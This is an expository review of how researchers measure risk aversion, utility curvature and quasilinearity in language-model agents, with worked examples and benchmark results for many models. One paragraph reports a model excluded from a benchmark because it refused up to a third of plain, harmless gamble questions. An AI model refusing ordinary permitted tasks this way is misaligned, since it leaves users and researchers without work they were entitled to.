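# Risk attitudes and utility curvature of language-model agents: what has been measured

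## Risk aversion, curved utility and quasilinear preferences

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions as well as writing text. Some of those actions involve money, such as bidding in an auction, booking a flight or bargaining over a contract. Economists describe such choices using the agent's risk attitude and utility curvature. Risk attitude is how the agent weighs sure amounts against gambles. Utility curvature is how far the value it places on a good, plotted against quantity, departs from a straight line. Researchers now measure both in language models, mostly with methods adapted from experiments on people.

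Auctions, compensation schemes and many other procedures for reaching efficient agreements use payments, and their guarantees usually depend on participants having quasilinear preferences, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to an agent however much money it already has. People satisfy this condition only roughly. Measuring whether language models satisfy it closely enough requires separating several ideas that people commonly group together as "risk aversion".

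### Certainty equivalents and curvature

A gamble that pays $50 or $150 with equal probability has an expected value (EV) of $100, where EV is the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tests nine language models on gambles of exactly this form, with EVs from $10 to $10 million. The research organization Rethink Priorities led the study.

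The certainty equivalent (CE) of the gamble is the sure amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. An agent that would give up the gamble for $90 but not for $80 has a CE between those amounts. The risk premium is EV minus CE, as a share of EV, so an agent with a CE of $85 has a risk premium of 15%. The premium is positive for a risk-averse agent, zero for a risk-neutral agent and negative for a risk-seeking agent. The idea goes back to Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964, reprinted 2013), which related the premium to the utility function for money. Mikaelson and colleagues subtract EV from CE instead, so a result they report as −15% is a premium of 15% under the definition above.

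Predicting a CE requires a theory of choice, and the standard one is expected utility. In this theory, an agent assigns a utility u(x) to every amount x and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those utilities. The CE is then the amount whose utility equals that average. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* explains, such an agent is risk averse exactly when its utility function is concave, meaning that the curve flattens as money increases. This flattening is called diminishing marginal utility, because each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. The agent is risk neutral when the function is a straight line.

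Suppose an agent's utility is the natural logarithm of its money, and it has no money apart from a gamble that pays $50 or $150 with equal probability. The logarithms of 50 and 150 are 3.912 and 5.011, and their average, 4.461, is the logarithm of 86.60. So the agent would accept any sure sum above $86.60 in place of the gamble, which is worth $100 on average. Its risk premium is 13.4% of the gamble's expected value.

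The usual measure of curvature is the relative risk aversion coefficient, −x·u″(x)/u′(x), where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The coefficient is 0 for a straight line and 1 for logarithmic utility. Doubling an agent's money halves the utility of its next dollar if the coefficient is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if the coefficient is 2. For the gamble above, a coefficient of 0.5 gives a CE of $93.30, and a coefficient of 2 gives a CE of $75.

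These figures depend heavily on how much money the agent is assumed to have. If the logarithmic agent has $10,000 in the bank, its CE for the same gamble rises to $99.88. The premium nearly vanishes because a smooth utility curve is almost straight over a short range. An agent with $10,000 that still demanded a 13.4% premium on this gamble would need a coefficient above 100, compared with 1 for the logarithmic agent. A language model has no obvious bank balance, and prompts often don't mention one, so a researcher who estimates a coefficient from its choices must decide whether to treat the prize as all the money it has. That decision can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

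### Quasilinear preferences and side payments

*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) formally defines an agent's utility as quasilinear if, for every option a and every payment z, it equals v(a) − z, where v(a) is the option's value to the agent in money. Some textbooks use the word more loosely and allow the payment term to be nonlinear. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) does this, but assumes a linear term for nearly all its results.

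Quasilinear preferences simplify side-payment mechanisms. A side payment is money, or another transferable good, that one party gives another to make an agreement acceptable. Suppose two companies must agree on a date for a joint shipment. The early date is worth $60 more than the late one to the first company, and the late date is worth $40 more than the early one to the second. If the first pays the second $50 and they ship early, each ends up $10 better off than with the late date and no payment. Any payment between $40 and $60 would leave both better off. With quasilinear preferences, the companies can find the better date by comparing $60 with $40, regardless of which company is richer, because the payment doesn't change either value. They can therefore choose the date separately from deciding how to divide the gains.

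Payments can also get agents to report honestly. In a Groves mechanism, each agent declares how much it values every option, and the operator picks the option with the highest declared total. Each agent then receives the sum of what the others declared for that option, minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. Shoham and Leyton-Brown prove that an agent does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others do. Its final utility is its true value for the chosen option plus the others' declared values, minus a constant. The operator maximizes the same sum with the agent's declared value in place of its true one, so if the agent reports truthfully, the operator picks the option that maximizes the agent's utility.

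In the shipping example, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the best-known member of the family, would charge the first company $40, the loss that the early date imposes on the second. If the first company declared only $30 to avoid the charge, it would save $40 but lose a date it values at $60.

The proof relies on quasilinearity when it adds value and money in one sum. Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, splits this assumption into two parts. The first is that an agent's wealth does not change how it values the options. The second, known as transferable utility, is that taking a dollar from one agent lowers its utility by as much as giving that dollar to another raises the other's. Nehama shows that truthful reporting requires only the first part. The operator could therefore fine one agent in dollars and another in some quite different currency, provided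 that each fine can vary continuously. This relaxation is useful for artificial agents because it is far from clear that two models value any one thing equally.

Even fully quasilinear preferences do not guarantee that an efficient mechanism exists. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) restates a classic theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite about risk-neutral agents whose utility is additive in money. According to the theorem, no mechanism can guarantee efficient trade between one buyer and one seller with private values if participation is voluntary and no outsider covers the losses.

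### Income effects

An income effect is a change in what an agent would pay for something because its wealth or budget has changed. Suppose an agent's utility is ln(money), plus 0.1 if it owns a certain item. With wealth w, the highest price p it would pay solves ln(w − p) + 0.1 = ln(w), so p is w(1 − e^−0.1), or about 9.5% of its wealth. That is $9.52 for an agent with $100 and $95.16 for an agent with $1,000. A quasilinear agent that values the item at $10 would pay up to $10 at either wealth level.

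Unlike a quasilinear agent, the same agent also has different buying and selling prices. If it has $100 and already owns the item, it will not sell it for less than $10.52, about a dollar more than it would have paid to buy it.

Suppose two of these logarithmic agents have identical tastes, but one has $100 and owns the item, while the other has $1,000 and does not. The richer agent would pay up to $95.16 and the poorer one would sell for anything above $10.52, so a sale at $50 benefits both. If we swap their bank balances, no sale takes place, because the owner now wants at least $105.17 and the other agent can offer only $9.52. Who should have the item therefore depends on who had the money, a question the mechanism designer hoped to leave aside.

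Ma and colleagues find that the property that matters for truthful mechanisms is slightly weaker than quasilinearity. The extra amount an agent would pay for one option over another must stay constant, whatever it is already paying for the second. The logarithmic agent with $100 fails this test, because after a $50 fee it would add only $4.76 for the item, half of what it would have offered before. Their main theorem applies when there are three or more options and the possible agents include every quasilinear type plus a single type that fails the test. In that case, the only mechanism that is truthful and deterministic, can select any option, leaves no participant worse off and pays no subsidies is a dictatorship, in which one agent picks its favorite option at preset prices.

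This worst-case result covers mechanisms that must be exactly truthful for every conceivable set of values, and it doesn't estimate the loss when real agents' preferences deviate from quasilinearity by, say, 2%. The problem disappears under the same requirements when there are only two options. Human markets routinely rely on the quasilinear approximation, even though, according to *Multiattribute Procurement Auctions*, scholars in economics and decision science have observed that quasilinear preferences may be rare in practice. Ma and colleagues list some of the reasons: budget limits, lack of ready cash, wealth effects, risk aversion, and currencies such as points that an agent cannot freely exchange. The last reason is relevant here because experiments on language models often pay in points or tokens.

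### Risk aversion without income effects

Risk aversion and wealth effects, which appear next to each other on that list, are different failures, and an agent can have either without the other, though writers often merge them. For example, an agent with utility −exp(−0.01(value + money)), where "value" is the dollar value of whatever it owns, is risk averse because the curve flattens. But value and money enter only through their sum, so an item worth $10 to this agent is worth $10 at any level of wealth.

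The table compares four agents. The first two value the item at $10. The last agent's utility equals the amount of money it has, multiplied by e^0.1 (about 1.105) if it owns the item.

| Utility | CE of the $50/$150 gamble, no other money | CE of the same gamble with $10,000 in the bank | Highest price for the item at $100 | Highest price for the item at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| value + money | $100 | $100 | $10 | $10 |
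| −exp(−0.01(value + money)) | $87.99 | $87.99 | $10 | $10 |
| ln(money), + 0.1 with the item | $86.60 | $99.88 | $9.52 | $95.16 |
| money, × e^0.1 with the item | $100 | $100 | $9.52 | $95.16 |

A researcher who offered only the $50/$150 gamble would barely be able to distinguish the exponential agent, which values it at $87.99, from the logarithmic agent, which values it at $86.60. But the two agents respond very differently to a change in wealth. The multiplying agent would pass any test of risk neutrality over money and still pay ten times as much for the item when it is ten times as rich. Income effects depend on how an agent ranks sure outcomes, while risk attitude appears only when the agent faces a gamble. Nehama calls preferences like the exponential agent's "quasi-linear in disguise" because, over sure outcomes, it chooses exactly as an agent with utility value + money would.

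Some mechanisms give an agent with exponential utility the same incentives as a risk-neutral one. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An agent that knows its own value should bid that value, because its bid decides only whether it wins, and it wants to win at any price below its value and at none above. This holds for the exponential agent too, since it also prefers more surplus to less and bidding its value is best whatever the others bid. If the agent is unsure of its value, its risk attitude affects its bid. Suppose the item is equally likely to be worth $0 or $200. A risk-neutral agent bids $100, while the exponential agent bids its certainty equivalent, $56.62, so the item may go to a bidder who expects less from it.

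Mechanisms that rely on expected payments are more fragile. Suppose a randomized mechanism gives a truthful agent a gain of $110 or $10 with equal probability, while some lie would guarantee $50. A risk-neutral agent tells the truth because the gamble's average gain is $60. The exponential agent values the gamble at only $47.99, so it lies. Computer scientists call a mechanism truthful in expectation if honesty maximizes each agent's average payoff. Dughmi and Peres (2012) address the common complaint that such mechanisms need risk-neutral participants in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*.

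Their solution is for the operator to insure the agents against risk. The operator calculates what a truthful agent would gain on average, then adjusts each payment so that the agent gets exactly that amount whatever the random outcome. In the example, a truthful agent now gets $60 for certain. Lying still yields at most $60 on average, and any remaining risk makes it less attractive to a risk-averse agent. The operator does not need to know how risk averse the agents are, but it must bear the risk itself and be able to calculate each agent's average gain, and money may have to flow in both directions between operator and agents. The proof also assumes that utility is a function of value minus payment, as it is for the exponential agent, so the insurance solves the problem of risk aversion but not that of income effects. For language models, a positive risk premium alone is therefore less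 worrying than evidence of income effects.

### What a certainty equivalent leaves open

Under expected utility, a low CE can only come from a curved utility function, so choices between gambles reveal the curvature, and risk aversion is equivalent to diminishing marginal utility of money. Other theories allow an agent to dislike risk itself. *Price of Anarchy for Mechanisms with Risk-Averse Agents* (2018) mentions a family of models from portfolio theory in which an agent ranks gambles by their average minus a penalty for their spread. The $50/$150 gamble has a standard deviation of $50, so an agent that values every dollar equally but subtracts 0.268 times the standard deviation has a CE of $86.60, the same as the logarithmic agent's.

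We can't distinguish these two agents from a single certainty equivalent. Offering gambles of the same shape at larger stakes wouldn't help, because if the agents have no other money, both certainty equivalents grow in proportion to the stakes. Giving each agent $10,000 in the bank would distinguish them, because the logarithmic agent's risk premium would shrink to almost nothing while the other agent's penalty for spread would stay the same. We could also use trades without any risk, for instance by asking how many hours of work each agent would do for a first $100 and for a second.

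Someone who takes a small sure sum over a slim chance of a large one may want certainty, or may have no use for the large sum. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to distinguish these motives in their study. They reasonably add that the ambiguity mainly affects models whose certainty equivalent (CE) falls below the expected value (EV). If a model maximizes the expected number of dollars, and nothing suggests that dollars become more valuable to it as they accumulate, then risk neutrality is by far the simplest explanation.

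### Four conditions, and whose utility

Payment-based mechanisms can fail at several different points, so the evidence on language models has to answer four questions. An agent comes close enough to quasilinear if it meets these conditions:

1. The value it places on money is nearly linear at the relevant stakes. An agent that is close to linear over $100 may not be over $1 million. Shoham and Leyton-Brown defend the assumption of risk neutrality partly on the ground that mechanisms often move only moderate sums.
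2. It has no income effects. What it would pay for an outcome does not shift with its wealth, its budget or what it has already spent.
3. It has one money value per outcome, however the question comes. If a flight is worth $300 to an agent and another is worth $220, it should be indifferent between them when the first costs $80 more. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, build a statistical test on this requirement.
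4. Payments actually affect what it does. A fine that leaves an agent's behavior unchanged cannot keep it honest, and a reward that does not matter to it cannot compensate it for anything.

The first two conditions concern the shape of a utility function. The third is that a single utility function exists, which economists can usually assume in theory but nobody can assume for a language model. The fourth is rarely an issue for people, because they can spend what they earn.

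All four also leave open whose utility is meant. A model's default preference is what it chooses when the prompt does not specify a trade-off. In a choice for another, the model acts for a principal, the person or organization it serves, and has to estimate what that principal would want. Ford and colleagues study this case by having models read a description of a traveler or a tenant and state what that person would pay. Under an assigned payoff, the model is told in the prompt to maximize a function, such as value minus price.

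Results from one of these settings may not carry over to the others. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models the same token gambles on behalf of the model itself, a human and another AI, and several models' certainty equivalents changed when only the beneficiary changed. In some of their realistic scenarios, including one on agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model its goal was to maximize a certain quantity, which replaces the model's default preference with an assigned payoff.

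The conditions matter differently in each case. When the prompt assigns a payoff of value minus price, the value of money is linear and income effects are ruled out by construction, so the remaining test is whether the model follows the formula. A model buying for a household that has only $1,000 should show income effects because the household has them, and it would serve the household badly if it bid like a quasilinear agent. When a mechanism pays the model itself, the outcome depends on the model's own default preferences. The fourth condition should then be checked first, because the curvature of the model's utility for money matters little if the model does not care about being paid.

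## Choices between gambles and sure amounts

The simplest way to find an agent's certainty equivalent is to hold a gamble fixed, vary the sure amount, and see where the agent's choice switches. Economists call a series of such questions a multiple price list.

### The multiple price list

The standard version for people comes from the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002). Their list has ten rows, each offering a choice between two lotteries. The safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both lotteries have a 10% chance of paying their higher prize, and this chance rises by ten percentage points with each row. The safer lottery is still worth more on average in row 4 ($1.76 against $1.60), but the riskier one is worth more in row 5 ($1.98 against $1.80). A risk-neutral person therefore switches to the riskier lottery in row 5, while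 a risk-averse person stays with the safer one for longer. The experimenter then picks one row at random and pays out the lottery the person chose there, which gives people a reason to answer every row honestly.

Most people are risk averse. Holt and Laury classified 56–81% of participants as risk averse, 13–29% as risk neutral and 6–15% as risk loving, depending on the condition (cited in Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, 2024).

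Estimating curvature from the switching row requires extra assumptions. Someone who chooses the safer lottery six times has a relative risk aversion coefficient between about 0.4 and 0.7, but only if the coefficient is the same at every amount of money and the prizes are all the money the person has. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) challenges this inference. It shows that a utility function that curves one way over small prizes and the other way over large ones can explain any number of safe choices, and it finds no correlation in its own data between the number of safe choices and concave utility.

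A list that sets one gamble against a range of sure amounts avoids part of this problem. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) use such lists in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, for example setting a 50% chance of $10 against every whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10. The rows on either side of the switch bracket a person's CE, whatever the shape of their utility function. Researchers need to assume a shape only to convert the CE into a coefficient.

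Early work on language models used several other methods. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT divide budgets between risky assets. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths told a model that it had $100 and asked for the most it would pay to enter a gamble. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Liu, Tang and colleagues found that models' risk attitudes suited the person they were playing reasonably well in simple settings but less well in complex ones.

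### The Rethink Priorities benchmark

The benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues uses price lists to test nine models. Five are from American companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The other four are from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. Each choice is between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes.

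People usually see the whole list at once, but the models generally see one row per prompt, with no mention of the others, so that the range of offers cannot influence the answer. The researchers also swap the order of the two options, in case a model favors whichever comes first.

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers ask each question many times (50 in the experiments below) and record how often the model takes the sure amount. They then fit a logistic curve, in which the probability of taking a sure amount x is 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bx))). The certainty equivalent (CE) is the amount at which this probability is 50%, or −a/b. For example, if a model takes the sure option 20% of the time at 9 tokens, 80% of the time at 10, never below 9 and always above 10, its CE is 9.5.

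Asking about each row separately also reveals mistakes that a printed list would hide. A person marks only one switching point on a printed list, but a model asked row by row can accept 8 tokens, refuse 9 and accept 10. Mikaelson and colleagues exclude an experiment from a model's pooled profile if the choices clearly reverse like this, or if the model picks an obviously worse option at one end of the list.

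### Why a risk-neutral model scores 9.5

Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations to see how risk attitudes have changed over time. Each model chose between the same gamble, which pays 20 tokens or nothing, and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. The researchers asked the model to work out which option was better for itself but didn't say what tokens were for, so the test measures a default preference.

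Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent (CE) rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The averages for smaller models changed less steadily. The "mini" model's rose from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in the next, while the "nano" model's was still only 7.06 at GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, the averages for all three sizes were within half a token of the value the researchers treat as perfect risk neutrality.

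The benchmark for perfect risk neutrality is about 9.5 tokens, even though the gamble is worth 10 on average, because the sure amounts around that value are one token apart. A model that maximizes expected value turns down 9 tokens and accepts 11. If it also accepts 10, where the two options tie, its choices switch between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve puts the switch point halfway. A model that chose at random at the tie would score 10, and one that always gambled there would score 10.5.

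So the score of 9.5 depends on how models break ties. In a separate study, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between 50/50 gambles and sure outcomes, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. When the two options had the same expected value (EV), most models took the gamble only 10.8–38.1% of the time. When the EVs differed, five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, followed EV closely, taking the gamble in at least 94.3% of cases where its EV was higher and in at most 10% where it was lower.

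The small lotteries that Fish and colleagues use have the same quirk. Each offers a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 against sure whole-dollar amounts, so only the 50% lottery can produce a tie. A model that maximizes EV and takes the sure $5 gets a CE of $4.50 on that lottery, and exactly $2.50 and $7.50 on the other two. Its CE is therefore about 17 cents below EV on average, or 1.7% of the prize. Fourteen of the 29 models in the main analysis have exactly this score. The 547 human participants averaged 41 cents below EV, but the groups differ mainly in how much their members vary, with a standard deviation of $1.59 among people and 16 cents among models.

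The list's steps are also too coarse to separate a risk-neutral agent from a slightly risk-averse one, because any agent with a CE above 9 and below 10 makes the same choices as the EV maximizer and scores 9.5. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility and 100 tokens already in hand has a CE of √(100 × 120) − 100, or 9.54 tokens, so it too refuses 9 and accepts 10. A logarithmic agent with any wealth above 40.5 tokens would pass as risk neutral on this list. GPT-4.1's average of 7.57 matches a logarithmic agent with about 12 tokens. One could therefore describe the whole trend from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 as a rise in assumed wealth, with no change in the utility function.

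Readers need not take that description literally, since the expected-value explanation is simpler and newer models' written reasoning usually consists of an expected-value calculation. But linear utility over 20 tokens is a modest result, and larger stakes are a better test.

### Stakes from $10 to $10 million

In their stakes experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues raise the expected value (EV) of the $50/$150 gamble from $10 to $10 million, keeping the payoffs at 0.5 and 1.5 times EV. They pair each gamble with 41 sure amounts spaced 2.5% of EV apart, so breaking ties toward the sure amount creates an apparent risk premium of only about 1.25%. The prompt includes the gamble's EV and an instruction to reason before answering, but doesn't mention a beneficiary or any existing wealth.

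The table gives the risk premiums at both ends of the range. The coefficients of relative risk aversion, r, are calculated here from the premiums published by Mikaelson and colleagues, assuming that the agent has no other money. The certainty equivalent as a share of expected value is then [(0.5^(1−r) + 1.5^(1−r))/2]^(1/(1−r)).

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Coefficient at $10 | Coefficient at $10 million |
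|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 |

At the top stake, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a sure payment of about $7.6 million in place of a gamble worth $10 million on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol would require about $9.2 million. Both amounts are noticeably below the $10 million that linear utility implies.

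Risk premiums are hard to compare between gambles of different shapes. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens also implies a 24% premium, but it corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of only 0.29 if the model has no other tokens. The token gamble can leave the agent with nothing, so even mild utility curvature produces a large premium.

The coefficients also depend on assumed wealth. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had logarithmic utility and wealth of W million dollars, not stated in the prompt, with W about 6. Its CE for the largest gamble, in millions, would be √((W + 5)(W + 15)) − W, or about 9.2. This agent also has a premium of 8% at the top stake, but its coefficient is 1 rather than 0.6. Its premium would be 1.8% at $1 million, 0.2% at $100,000, and too small to detect at $10. One fixed utility function can therefore produce risk neutrality at $10 and caution at $10 million.

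This explanation fits the other three frontier models less well. A logarithmic agent with $15 would show the 5% premium that Opus 5 and Gemini have at $10, but its premium would reach 13% at $1,000 and then barely move. Hidden wealth makes a logarithmic agent's premium climb from about 1% to 12% as the stakes grow a hundredfold, but Mikaelson and colleagues describe a progressive increase across the experiment's millionfold range. Sonnet's 24% premium is too high for any logarithmic agent, whose premium on this gamble can't exceed 13.4% however poor it is. And if Sonnet had $10,000 in wealth, its 10% premium on a $10 gamble would imply a risk-aversion coefficient of about 800, which makes no sense as a description of how much it values money.

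A gradual rise looks more like caution that grows with the size of the numbers. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may be copying people, whose relative risk aversion also rose with the stakes when Holt and Laury used real payoffs. They also suggest that training for safe behavior may have made models more careful when more seems to depend on the decision. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations from each other or from curved utility.

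The two flat lines, which suggest that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B value money almost linearly up to $10 million, need even more care because both models behaved differently in the same researchers' "anchor study". That study used plain dollar gambles with EVs from $4 to $200 and several widths. On the widest gambles, which pay either nothing or twice the EV, Llama's premium rose from 15% at $4 to 38% at $200, while Qwen took the sure amount at every step. Marks and Vollberg also found Llama 4 Maverick rather insensitive to EV: it took the gamble 31.9% of the time when the gamble was worth more and 22.8% of the time when it was worth less. One plausible reason for the difference between these results and the flat lines is that the stakes prompt supplies the EV, so a weaker model only has to compare two numbers.

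The anchor study gives steadier results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which switched at the first step below expected value on every list. GLM-5.2 was the most cautious model. Its risk premium on the widest gambles grew from 31% at $4 to 68% at $200, while Kimi K3's grew from 20% to 32%. (These percentages are converted from the normalized scores that Mikaelson and colleagues report.) A fiftyfold increase in stakes therefore affects some current models strongly and others not at all, even within the range of everyday transactions.

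### Long shots and advice to users

Fish and colleagues found that models differ little on $10 lotteries, because many treat them as arithmetic exercises. They added five larger ones: a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of $1,000, and a 1% chance of $10 million or of $1 billion. In the prompt, a user asks for advice on which option to take, so the models are choosing for someone else. The premium averaged 32% across the 29 models, ranging from 5% for Grok 4.3 to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had a premium of 39%, although it was almost risk neutral in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests.

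Very different agents can produce averages like these. An agent with a risk-aversion coefficient of only 0.16 and no other money would have an average premium of 32% over the five lotteries, mostly because of the two long shots. An agent with logarithmic utility and $50,000 would average about 40%, with premiums below 1% on each of the $1,000 lotteries and above 97% on the long shots. It would value a 1% chance of $10 million at about $2,700. This second agent is a reasonable approximation of an ordinary saver. Neither average comes from Fish and colleagues.

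When Fish and colleagues offered that gamble, which has an expected value of $100,000, against a certain $30,000, Claude Opus 5 recommended the sure amount and Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble. For a user with $50,000, Opus gave much better advice. A high risk premium here may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about the user's finances, and it is weak evidence of how the model would value money of its own.

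Results for the newest models are incomplete. Fish and colleagues also ran the large lotteries on seven models released after September 25, 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, but mainly to test whether survey answers predict models' advice. Two of the seven, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed the screening for competence and consistency. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused so many questions. Even on plain gambles with no story, it refused up to a third of the time in some conditions, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused.

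### The St. Petersburg game

Price lists use gambles whose EV is easy to calculate. The St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle, has an infinite EV. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the EV (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, and so on without end), yet people will pay only a few dollars to play.

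In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli used logarithmic utility to explain why people will pay only a small amount to play the St. Petersburg game, even though its expected payout is infinite. An agent with logarithmic utility would pay up to $10.95 to play if it had $1,000 and up to $20.88 if it had $1 million, an increase of about a dollar for each doubling of its wealth.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a gamble with infinite expected value (EV). Each model was tested at two settings of temperature, which controls how random its answers are. At temperature 0.7, 26 models gave finite bids, with a median of $10. At temperature 0, 25 did, with a median of $20. Most models still gave finite bids when the prompt made them calculate the EV first, so they weren't just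 overlooking that it is infinite.

On their own, these bids fit Bernoulli's theory well, but the models' bids for a version of the game that ends after 20 tosses do not. A player who throws 20 tails in a row receives 2^20 dollars, and the EV is exactly $21. The limit would lower the bid of an agent with logarithmic utility and $1,000 by less than a cent, because the outcomes it removes are so unlikely. Most models bid $21. At temperature 0.7, 26 of the 28 models fell into a category that Huang and colleagues define as bidding exactly the EV, or an infinite or impossible amount.

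These answers are hard to reconcile with any utility function. The unlimited game pays at least as much as the short one for every sequence of tosses, so nobody who prefers more money to less should bid more for the short one. But half of the models bid $10 or less for the unlimited game, and only two fell outside the category for the short one, so at least a dozen must have bid more for the short game. Most likely, these models bid the expected value when it is a usable number and give a conventional, cautious-sounding answer when it isn't.

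Another version sets the model's wealth at $100 or $10,000, which helps show whether willingness to pay depends on wealth. An agent with logarithmic utility would bid about $8 at the lower wealth and about $14 at the higher. Only five models showed a similarly moderate increase. Ten changed their bids little or not at all, and 13 were classified as bidding the whole endowment or an infinite amount. An EV maximizer should stake everything on a game with infinite EV, so those 13 models' answers are evidence of a budget limit, not of curved utility.

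When the researchers offered 100 plays of a gamble to models that each had $10,000, about half bid the maximum of $100 per play. A model bidding that much would usually have lost more than $8,000.

Asking models to imagine they were human had little effect. At temperature 0, bids fell in 32 of 140 comparisons, rose in 22 and stayed the same in 86. When assigned occupations, 24 of 28 models did not raise their bids steadily from a farm-produce sorter to a nurse to an information-systems manager. But if wealth were proportional to these jobs' average wages, a logarithmic agent's bid would rise by less than $3 from the lowest-paid job to the highest-paid, so a model that rounds to the nearest $10 could easily show no change.

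Huang and colleagues also compared three Qwen base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. At temperature 0, the instruction-tuned version bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same in 18 and more in five. At temperature 0.7, the counts were 20, 18 and ten. Tuning also made the models less likely to bid a mathematical limit such as the expected value or the whole endowment, whereas successive generations of OpenAI models became more likely to do so. Three pairs of small models from one company provide only weak evidence about training in general, but the results suggest that instruction tuning alone does not make models maximize expected value.

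## Utility functions estimated from many risky choices

A certainty equivalent describes an agent's attitude to one gamble. To predict how the agent would choose between new gambles, researchers need its whole utility function. They usually assume a formula for this function with a few unknown numbers, offer the agent many choices, and find the numbers that best predict those choices.

The choice of utility formula determines how an agent's caution changes with wealth, regardless of the data. If utility is −exp(−a × money), the agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble never depends on its wealth. If utility is money raised to a fixed power, a richer agent is less cautious about the same gamble. With quadratic utility, x − βx², the agent becomes more cautious as x grows, and above x = 1/(2β) it prefers less money to more. An estimate based on one of these formulas can't show whether the formula's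 assumption about wealth is true, and mechanisms that use payments depend on that assumption.

### Treating a model's scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, start from the way a language model picks its next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model computes a score s_i, called a logit, for every possible token i. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

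P(i) = e^(s_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_j/τ)

Here τ is the temperature.

Economists get the same formula from the random utility model. In this model, an agent's utility for option i is U_i = s_i + τε_i, a fixed part plus noise, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that ε is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The probability that the agent picks i then takes three steps to find:

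1. Fix ε_i at x. Option i beats option j if ε_j is below x + (s_i − s_j)/τ, which has probability exp(−e^(−x) · e^((s_j − s_i)/τ)).
2. Multiply these probabilities for all the rivals, then multiply by the density of ε_i, which is e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)). The result is e^(−x) · exp(−K e^(−x)), where K is the sum of e^((s_j − s_i)/τ) over all options, including i itself.
3. Integrate over x, substituting t = e^(−x). The integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity is 1/K, which is the softmax probability of i.

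A model that chooses between "A" and "B" by applying softmax to their scores, s_A and s_B, therefore makes each choice with the same probability as an agent whose utilities are s_A and s_B plus Gumbel noise. The economist Daniel McFadden used the softmax formula in 1972 to infer people's utilities from their choices. Researchers can read these scores directly from an open model, whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

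The equivalence holds for anything that uses softmax, including a spam filter, so it doesn't show that language models have preferences. Calling the scores utilities is informative only if the scores depend on what the options offer and stay the same when irrelevant details change. Buchanan and Foster test whether the scores meet these conditions before estimating risk attitudes.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

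In their task, the prompt describes two options for "your annual financial portfolio" and gives the expected return and standard deviation of each. It ends with "I choose Option", so the model's next token is its answer. Expected returns range from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The prompt doesn't explain how to weigh return against risk, so the task measures a default preference.

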